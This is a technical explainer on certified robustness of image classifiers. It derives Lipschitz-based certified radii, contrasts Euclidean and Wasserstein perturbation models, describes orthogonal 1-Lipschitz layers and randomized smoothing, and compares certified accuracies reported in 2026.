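# Lipschitz bounds and certified robustness: Euclidean and Wasserstein perturbations compared

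## Distances, Lipschitz constants and what a certificate guarantees

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It has certified robustness at an input if someone has proved that no change to that input below a stated size alters the assigned class. The size of a change can be measured in several ways. For an image, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The Wasserstein distance measures how much of a quantity has to move, and how far. A proof that uses one of these distances need not hold for the other.

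Interest in such proofs goes back to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unchanged to a person but that a trained network puts in a different class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the subject to two groups that worked independently. Battista Biggio and colleagues searched for inputs that evade a classifier by solving a minimization problem, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. Small random noise seldom produces an adversarial example, but a deliberate search finds one with little computation.

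Many defences followed, but most failed against better searches for adversarial examples. The most successful was adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data. Even then, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one can claim only that a particular attack found no adversarial example. A certificate guarantees that no attack, including one not yet invented, can succeed within the changes that the proof covers.

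### What a certificate covers

The perturbation model (or threat model, in papers with a security background) is the set of changed inputs that a robustness claim covers. It is usually a ball of all inputs x′ whose distance d(x, x′) from the original input x is at most some radius. A certificate at x is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer on the whole ball, and its radius is the certified radius.

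Cohen and colleagues illustrate the size of a Euclidean radius using images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255 levels on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, ten pixels by 80 levels each, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input for which the classifier gives a different answer. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the same distance. A missing or tiny certificate is therefore weak evidence of fragility, because a network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify because its distance to the decision boundary has a closed formula, but the radii may be too small to matter.

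A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate at that image means it makes the same mistake throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the classifier is in use, and no current method comes close to that. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a classifier that gives every input the same answer has an infinite certified radius everywhere.

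The standard score is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least a given radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) still reports this score, for networks with more than a billion parameters. The score means little unless the radius is also given. One of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, labelled 67% of test images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 49% at Euclidean radius 0.5. At radius 3.0, the best of their classifiers reached 12%.

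### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A common route to a certificate is to bound how fast the classifier's output can change. A real-valued function g is L-Lipschitz in the distance d if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant of g is the smallest L that works, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It depends on the distance d as well as on g, so the same function can have different constants under different distances.

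The Lipschitz condition applies to a classifier's scores, because its answer jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary and so cannot satisfy the condition. A typical classifier computes a score F_j(x) for each class j and answers with the class y that has the highest score. The margin is the gap between F_y(x) and the next highest score.

Now suppose that for each rival class j the difference F_y − F_j is L_j-Lipschitz in d. Moving from x to x′ can then reduce that difference by at most L_j · d(x, x′):

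F_y(x′) − F_j(x′) ≥ F_y(x) − F_j(x) − L_j · d(x, x′).

The right-hand side stays positive as long as d(x, x′) is less than (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_j. If this holds for every rival j, then y still has the highest score at x′. The prediction is therefore the same for every x′ with

d(x, x′) < min over j ≠ y of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_j.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state this result for a family of norms that includes the Euclidean one, and picture it as a double cone. From its value at x, the score difference can fall no faster than a line of slope −L_j, and the certificate ends where that line reaches zero. The proof doesn't require the distance to come from a norm or the inputs to be images, so it also applies to the Wasserstein distance. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe a text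 classifier certified in the same way, where the distance is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace. In every case, the hard part is finding a value of L_j that is valid for the chosen distance and small enough to be useful.

The class that limits the radius need not be the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 1.0 with L_j = 2 and another class trails by 1.5 with L_j = 5, the runner-up could catch up at distance 0.5, but the other class could do so at 0.3.

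A small Lipschitz constant also does not make a network robust by itself. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, observe that rescaling a network's output changes its Lipschitz constant L but not its predictions. Dividing all the scores by 100 divides both the margin and L by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. Training for certified robustness must therefore increase the ratio of the margin to L.

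L_j only has to hold near the input being certified. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees specific to a single input. They bounded the Lipschitz constants of the score differences only inside a ball of radius R around that input, so the certificate is the smaller of R and the ratio above. They reasoned that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a global constant mostly reflects the sharp parts. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

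### Where the √2 comes from

Papers on Euclidean robustness usually write the certified radius as

margin / (√2 · L),

where L is now a single Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores, with Euclidean distance on both the input and the output. The √2 converts this one constant into a bound on score differences.

If the input moves by a Euclidean distance ε, the list of scores moves by at most L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. So if the winner's score changes by a and a rival's by b, then a² + b² ≤ (L·ε)². In the worst case, the winner's score falls and the rival's rises, which reduces the gap between them by |a| + |b|. Under the constraint, this sum is largest when both changes have size L·ε/√2, which gives a total of √2·L·ε. Setting that total equal to the margin gives the certified radius, ε = margin/(√2·L). Tsuzuku and colleagues use this argument in their proof.

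Luo and colleagues derive a factor of 2^(1−1/p) for the general ℓp norm, where p = 2 is the Euclidean case. The factor is 1 for the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes. It is 2 for the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest single change, because both scores can then move by the full L·ε. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same ℓ∞ result in a slightly different form, with the certificate equal to half the margin divided by L.

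Bounding the Lipschitz constant of each difference F_y − F_j directly avoids the conversion and often gives a larger radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer a variant that does this by bounding the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last, then multiplying by the Euclidean length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. They used this variant for the certificates in their experiments.

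### One margin, three radii

The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function g can be bounded by bounding its gradient, the list of g's sensitivities to each pixel. A small step δ changes g by about ∇g · δ, the sum over pixels of sensitivity times change. The largest value of this sum over all steps of size 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of the gradient. On a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant of g for a given input norm is therefore the largest dual norm that its gradient reaches. Weng and colleagues use this rule and extend it to networks with ReLU units, which have kinks where no gradient exists, by using one-sided slopes.

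Each input norm thus calls for a different measurement of the same gradient:

- For Euclidean perturbations it is the Euclidean length of the gradient.
- For ℓ∞ perturbations it is the ℓ1 norm. An attacker who may change every pixel by the same small amount will push each one in the harmful direction, so all the sensitivities add up.
- For ℓ1 perturbations it is the largest entry in absolute value, because the attacker's best plan is to spend the whole budget on the most sensitive pixel.

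A linear classifier with two classes and three pixels is enough to see the effect. Let the score difference between the classes be

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.2,

and let the image be x = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Then g(x) = 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is the margin. The gradient is (2, −1, 2) everywhere.

| Distance on inputs | Dual norm of (2, −1, 2) | Certified radius | A smallest change that produces a tie |
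|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest entry: 2 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.30 | (−0.30, 0, 0) |
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | length: √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 | 0.6 / 3 = 0.20 | (−0.13, +0.07, −0.13) |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute entries: 5 | 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 | (−0.12, +0.12, −0.12) |

The last column confirms that none of the three radii could be larger. Hein and Andriushchenko prove more generally that the certificate for a linear classifier equals the true distance to the decision boundary. The three radii are in different units and describe balls of different shapes, so the table does not show that the classifier is most robust in ℓ1.

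The same example shows how the √2 can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. If one class has the score g = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.2 and the other always scores 0, the list of scores has Lipschitz constant 3, and the standard formula gives 0.6 / (3√2), about 0.14. If the scores are instead g/2 and −g/2, the predictions are the same on every image, but the constant drops to 3/√2 and the formula gives the exact value, 0.20.

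A deep network's gradient varies from input to input, but a certificate requires a bound on the gradient's norm that holds across the whole ball. The usual method is to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant separately and multiply the bounds, using the layers' spectral norms in the Euclidean case.

### The Wasserstein distance and its two uses

Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way does not change the distance between them under any of the three norms in the table. It can change the Wasserstein distance, which depends on where the pixels are.

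It compares two distributions of mass with the same total, and it is the least cost of turning one into the other by moving mass. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, apply it to images by treating brightness as mass and scaling each image so that its brightness sums to 1. A transport plan Π lists how much brightness Π_ij goes from pixel i to pixel j. The amounts leaving pixel i must add up to its old brightness x_i, and the amounts arriving at pixel j to its new brightness x′_j. Moving a unit of brightness from i to j costs C_ij. The distance is

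W(x, x′) = the minimum over all such plans of Σ Π_ij · C_ij.

When C_ij is the distance between the two pixels, the result is the 1-Wasserstein distance, or W1. The distance between locations that determines C_ij is called the ground distance.

The image (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) from the earlier example has three pixels in a row, one unit apart. Moving 0.1 of brightness from the first pixel to the second gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the brightness moved times the distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Moving it from the first pixel to the third gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the product is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Other ways to reach (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) have larger totals. For example, sending 0.1 from the first pixel to the third and another 0.1 from the third to the second gives a total of 0.3. The Wasserstein distance is defined as the minimum total, so it excludes these.

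The two new images are equally far from the original in Euclidean distance, at about 0.14, but in W1 one is twice as far away as the other. Yet the linear classifier's margin falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for the image nearer in W1 and does not change for the farther one, because the first and third pixels carry equal weight. The effect of moving brightness depends on how much the classifier's sensitivity differs between the source and destination pixels. All three attacks in the table change the total brightness, so none of them is a permitted Wasserstein perturbation at any radius.

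The pixel-mass Wasserstein model allows any change to an image within a given Wasserstein distance, with pixel brightness treated as mass. With a radius of 0.1, an attacker can move a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel, or a twentieth of it by two. Like a Euclidean certificate, a certificate in this model applies to one prediction on one image.

The distributional Wasserstein model uses the same mathematics, but the mass is now probability and the locations are whole data points. The ground distance is a distance between images, such as Euclidean distance. Suppose a data distribution consists of three equally likely images. Changing each image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 shifts the distribution by at most 0.1. So does changing one image by 0.3 and leaving the others alone. A bound on this shift limits only the average movement, so a few images may change a great deal if most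 hardly change. The bound can therefore limit the average loss, which is the classifier's mean penalty for errors over the distribution, but it cannot certify any single prediction. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the ground distance, a shift of size ρ in W1 raises the average loss by at most L·ρ.

The two Wasserstein perturbation models are easy to confuse because they share a name, so Wong and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), who perturb the data distribution. A Lipschitz bound that works for one model does not necessarily work for the other. The distributional model with a Euclidean ground distance requires a Euclidean Lipschitz bound on the loss, while the pixel-mass model requires the score differences to be Lipschitz in a distance built from pixel positions.

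### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a second way to obtain certificates, and it puts no constraint on the network. It runs any base classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common class. If the input shifts slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much, however erratic the base classifier is. The certified radius is larger when the winning class leads by a wider margin.

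Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method, because averaging over Gaussian noise gives a rescaled version of the vote shares a Lipschitz bound that depends only on the amount of noise. Nobody can compute a neural network's exact vote shares, so one has to estimate them by sampling, and the certificate holds with high probability instead of with certainty. Zhang and colleagues say this takes about 100,000 noisy copies of a single image, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant gets its certificate from one ordinary run.

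The choice of noise determines the distance in which a certificate holds. Cohen and colleagues proved that when Gaussian noise is added to the pixels and nothing is known about the base classifier except its vote shares, the perturbations that can be certified form exactly a Euclidean ball. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) instead adds noise to the flows of brightness between pixels, which gives the first certified defence designed for the pixel-mass Wasserstein model.

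## The case for the Euclidean ball

The argument for certifying in the Euclidean norm is that one can prove a lot in it. Engineers can build a deep network whose Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most 1 however many layers it has, and one ordinary run of the network then gives a certificate for any image. For a network without that structure, adding Gaussian noise to the input still gives a Euclidean certificate.

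### Multiplying the layers

A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a network F with K layers f₁, …, f_K,

Lip(F) ≤ Lip(f₁) · Lip(f₂) · … · Lip(f_K),

where Lip stands for the Lipschitz constant. So it is enough to bound each layer separately.

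Most layers are either linear maps or simple nonlinear functions called activations. A linear layer computes Wx + b. Subtracting two outputs cancels the offset b, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. In the Euclidean norm, this factor is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. The power method estimates it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most. Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, are also linear. Common activations have a Lipschitz constant of 1. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which never moves two numbers further apart.

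The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid Lipschitz bound, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. With twenty such pairs, the bound is about a trillion, while the true constant is still 1. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

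A wide margin therefore does not show that an ordinary trained network is robust. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A standard 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

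### Lengths that survive a matrix

The slack disappears if every layer stretches all directions equally. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and then

‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx = ‖x‖².

Orthogonal matrices are the rotations and reflections. They preserve the Euclidean length of every vector, and their products are also orthogonal. A stack of a hundred orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product bound.

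Far fewer matrices preserve the other ℓp norms than preserve the Euclidean norm. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which still has Euclidean length 1, but the ℓ1 norm has grown from 1 to 1.41 and the ℓ∞ norm has shrunk from 1 to 0.71. The only linear maps that preserve the ℓ1 norm are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some signs. This is because such a map must send corners to corners in the set of vectors whose ℓ1 norm is at most 1, and those corners are the vectors with a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. The same argument works for the ℓ∞ norm, with the centres of a cube's faces in place of the corners, and a classical theorem extends the result to every ℓp norm except the Euclidean one.

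Gradient descent can move through the orthogonal matrices of size 1,024 in small steps because they form a smooth surface with 523,776 dimensions. It cannot do this with the signed permutations, which are a finite set of isolated points. One can still keep a linear layer's ℓ∞ constant at 1 by limiting the size of its rows, but the layer will then shrink many of the signals that pass through it. This is one reason researchers have designed networks with a different kind of unit for the ℓ∞ norm.

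Shrinking does not harm the certificate, but it makes training harder. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) explain in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that a 1-Lipschitz layer can only shorten a gradient or preserve its length during backpropagation. If each of twenty layers halves the gradient, the first layer receives about a millionth of it and hardly learns. An orthogonal layer avoids this by preserving the gradient's length.

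The activation also has to preserve length, and ReLU does not, because it sets every negative value to zero. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin instead, which sorts the values in pairs, larger first. Reordering the values preserves length, and the function is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input. LipNeXt, the billion-parameter network of Hu and colleagues, takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. They prove that this kind of activation can reproduce MaxMin when the values are rotated before and after it.

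### Building an orthogonal layer

Ordinary gradient descent changes each entry of a matrix freely, so a single step usually destroys orthogonality. One solution is to train a different, unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one, for example with the exponential map.

1. Start with any square matrix θ of trainable numbers.
2. Compute A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A.
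3. Compute W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, and use W as the layer's weights.

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A). So WᵀW = I, and W is orthogonal for every θ.

Take a 2 × 2 matrix θ whose upper right entry is 0.7 and whose lower left entry is 0.2. Subtracting the transpose gives A = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. Its exponential is a rotation by 0.5 radians:

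W = [0.88, 0.48; −0.48, 0.88].

Each row has length 1 and the rows are perpendicular. If training changes the 0.7 to 0.8, the rotation angle becomes 0.6 radians and the matrix is still orthogonal.

The Cayley map starts from the same A but uses a matrix inversion instead of the infinite series. It computes W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), which for this example gives [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6].

During training, backpropagation through the map gives the gradient with respect to θ, so any standard optimizer works. After training, one can compute W once and store it. A network built from such layers and MaxMin activations has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the certified radius of an image is its margin divided by √2. This result assumes exact arithmetic, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives counterexamples to such certificates when computations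 are rounded.

Convolutions take more work. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. One can then apply the Cayley map to each matrix and transform back. This requires two Fourier transforms per layer each time the network runs.

Brau and colleagues sort the many published constructions by where they enforce the constraint:

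| Approach | Where the constraint acts | Weights during training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | An extra term in the loss | Close to orthogonal | The constant still has to be bounded separately |
| Parameterized layer | A map from free parameters to weights | 1-Lipschitz at every step | The map runs in every forward and backward pass |
| Manifold optimization | The optimizer's update rule | Orthogonal at every step, up to approximation error | No known version for convolution filters |

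The oldest of these approaches, the penalty, adds a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. With the right step size, gradient descent on this term alone moves each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In practice, only a few such steps are practical after each weight update, and the classification loss moves the weights in other directions.

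There are many parameterized layers, including those built with the exponential and Cayley maps. Some are 1-Lipschitz without being exactly orthogonal. BRONet, a 2025 network that held several of the best results before LipNeXt, builds its layers from reflections.

Manifold optimization trains W directly and changes the update rule. The optimizer first removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface of orthogonal matrices. It then multiplies W by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which rotates W slightly and keeps it orthogonal. Hu and colleagues noticed that large networks need small learning rates, so the exponential is always close to the identity, and two to four terms of its series after the identity are usually enough. Errors from cutting the series short add up, so the team replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the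 training data. Without that correction, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all Euclidean distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. They therefore use orthogonal matrices to mix the channels, and carry information across the image by shifting some channels one position up, down, left or right. Removing the shifts cut accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel cut it to 79.0%.

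Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, which is an obstacle to using transformers, otherwise the obvious architecture to scale up. The skip connections in ordinary image networks also make the constant hard to bound tightly. A block that computes x + g(x) has a constant of at most 1 + Lip(g), but this bound is usually loose, because it is exact only if g pushes the output in the same direction as x. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, made g a single convolution, so that the whole block is linear and the power method can estimate its constant directly. Their network, LiResNet, produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

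### Training for wide margins

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have useless certificates if its margins are close to zero. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, does not do enough to widen them. It turns the scores into probabilities (each proportional to e raised to the score) and takes minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Singla and colleagues point out that once this loss is small, it provides little gradient to widen the margin further, even if the network could do so. They therefore subtract a multiple of the certified radius from the loss for each correctly classified image.

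Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classification task itself. They choose a target radius ε and add an extra class, written ⊥, which stands for "no certificate at this radius". If the network's top class is j, the score of the extra class is

F_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of (F_i(x) + ε · K_ji),

where K_ji is a Lipschitz constant of the score difference F_j − F_i. This is the highest score that a rival could reach, relative to the winner, after a perturbation of size ε. If j still beats ⊥, then F_j(x) − F_i(x) is greater than ε · K_ji for every rival i, which is exactly the condition for a certified radius of at least ε.

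Training then applies ordinary cross-entropy to the longer list of scores, with the extra class never the right answer. If y is the true class, the loss is

−log [ e^F_y / (Σ_i e^F_i + e^F_⊥) ].

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for the true class and 1.2 and 0.5 for two others, the target radius is 0.5, and each K is √2. The extra class then scores 1.2 + 0.71 = 1.91, below the true class's 2.0, so the image is certified. Including the extra class raises the cross-entropy from 0.51 to 0.95, so training still pushes strongly for a wider margin. If the network's Lipschitz constants are not fixed, lowering K also lowers the loss, so training also makes the network less sensitive to changes in its input.

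Because K must hold for all inputs, it may be too pessimistic for any particular image, as Hein and Andriushchenko argued. Leino and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that if local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, then there is another classifier that gives the same answers on those points and certifies all of them with its global constant. Training isn't guaranteed to find that classifier, but a loss that contains the global constant penalizes steepness anywhere in the network, which should bring the global and local constants closer together.

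The extra class has a weakness when there are many classes, because its score depends only on the strongest rival class. Lowering that rival's score may let another take its place. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the strongest rival changed from one pass through the training data to the next for more than 30% of images during the first 100 passes. On CIFAR-10, the figure was about 10%.

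Their replacement, called EMMA, raises every rival's score at once:

−log [ e^F_y / Σ_i e^(F_i + ε_i · K_yi) ].

Here ε_i is the radius at which the true class is currently certified against class i, clipped to [0, ε], and the term for the true class is unchanged. If a rival class scores below the true class but the prediction is not yet certified against it at ε, the loss raises the rival's score to match that of the true class. In the example, both rivals' scores rise by 0.71. Replacing the extra class with EMMA increases the gradient pushing down the third class from 0.09 to 0.19 and reduces the gradient on the second class from 0.53 to 0.39. LipNeXt uses EMMA with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius.

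The scale of the scores matters during training, even though rescaling them afterwards leaves every certificate unchanged. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot produce large score differences between nearby images, so nearly all its predictions count as uncertain under cross-entropy. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, note that the usual fix, dividing the scores by a temperature τ in the loss, is the same as training a network with Lipschitz constant 1/τ. Raising the constant favours accuracy over robustness. In one of their experiments, the network's confidence best matched its accuracy at a constant of about 32. They use that match to choose the constant automatically.

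### Smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Gaussian smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without any of this engineering. Let p_A(x) be the probability that the base classifier answers A when one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of x. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, known as the probit. The probit is the rescaling that gives the vote shares their Lipschitz bound:

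Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) is (1/σ)-Lipschitz in the Euclidean distance,

whatever the base classifier is. Brau and colleagues credit this form of the result to Salman and colleagues (2019).

The guarantee depends on how far p_A could fall when the image x moves by δ. The base classifier outputs A on some region, and noisy copies of x land in that region with probability p_A. In the worst case, the region contains points that are likely as noisy copies of x but unlikely as noisy copies of x + δ. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these two likelihoods depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

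If such a region has probability p around x, its boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ. After the move, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖, so the new probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The probit of the probability has fallen by exactly ‖δ‖/σ. No other region gives a larger fall, so this is the limit for any base classifier. Swapping the two images gives the same limit on a rise.

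The radius follows from the Lipschitz argument for score differences. Let A be the most likely class and B the runner-up, and use G_A = Φ⁻¹(p_A) and G_B = Φ⁻¹(p_B) as their scores. Each is (1/σ)-Lipschitz, so their difference is (2/σ)-Lipschitz. Dividing the margin by that constant gives

R = (G_A − G_B) / (2/σ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues derived the same radius with a different proof. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two probits are 1.28 and −1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

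The probit makes large radii possible because it grows without limit as the vote becomes unanimous. The raw probabilities are also Lipschitz, with constant 1/(σ√(2π)), but they cannot differ by more than 1, so they cannot certify a radius above about 1.25σ.

Like the orthogonal construction, the proof relies on invariance under rotation. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every pixel has the same distribution after any rotation, so the bound depends only on the length of δ.

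### The price of sampling

The usual method for estimating p_A and p_B uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then thousands more to compute a high-confidence lower bound on p_A. This method replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Recent papers typically use 10,000 copies and allow a one in a thousand chance that the bound is wrong.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, whose probit is 3.2. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 3.8σ.

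*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows this cut-off. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified robust accuracy of 35.3% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.0. More noise extends the range but makes the images harder to recognize. With σ = 1.0, the certificates reached beyond radius 2, but accuracy on unperturbed images dropped from 86.6% to 48.0%.

Sun and colleagues let the noise level σ depend on the image. They prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet, this method reached a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better at the two smaller radii, with 64.4% and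 52.4%, but certified nothing at radius 2.0.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with ordinary smoothing took about 14 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take 39 hours. The adaptive version took about 23 seconds per image.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, using a local linear approximation of the network to work out the effect of the noise. It also reports 76.1% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Gains this large need independent checking, because a smoothing certificate requires a valid lower bound on p_A, and a linear approximation can provide one only if its error is bounded. The accuracy figures are also for ℓ1 balls, which are smaller than Euclidean balls of the same radius.

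Most of the recent progress in Euclidean smoothing comes from better base classifiers. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly under heavy noise, so researchers now first clean the image with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together act as the base classifier. But the denoiser makes mistakes, and its images differ from those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that produces especially misleading denoised images and train the classifier on those. On ImageNet, this raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1.0 from 59% to 64% compared with training on random noise.

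### Certified accuracies in 2026

The table compares LipNeXt, published in January 2026, with two recent sets of smoothing results. The radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are standard for 1-Lipschitz networks, are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Data and method | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified robust accuracy at each radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with generated training data | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 68.6% at 0.28; 55.8% at 0.42 |
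| CIFAR-10, smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 75.2% | 69.6% at 0.25; 62.8% at 0.5; 54.6% at 0.75; 46.6% at 1.0 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for radius 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1.0 |
| ImageNet, smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% (68% for radius 2.0) | 74% at 0.5; 64% at 1.0; 56% at 1.5; 40% at 2.0 |
| ImageNet, smoothing with fixed σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4% | 64.4% at 0.5; 52.4% at 1.0; 34.8% at 1.5; 0% at 2.0 |

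On CIFAR-10, the better method depends on the radius. At 0.14, LipNeXt's certified robust accuracy is higher than the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images. At 0.42, the smoothed classifier does better, with certified accuracy of at least 62.8% against LipNeXt's 55.8%. The 62.8% is its certified accuracy at 0.5, and every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.42.

On ImageNet at radius 1.0, smoothing certifies 64% of images in one study and 52.4% in the other, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their figures could be off by about nine points either way, but that is much smaller than the gap. Smoothing probably does better because it can use any base classifier, including large pretrained transformers, whereas LipNeXt has to learn everything within its constraint.

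Those who favour deterministic certificates reply that the constraint now reduces accuracy much less than it used to. The first deterministic result on ImageNet, by Hu, Zou and colleagues in 2023, was a certified robust accuracy of 35.0% at radius 0.14, with 45.6% accuracy on unperturbed images. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt improved on their network by eight points. Hu and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steadily with network size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, going from 64 million to a billion parameters raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

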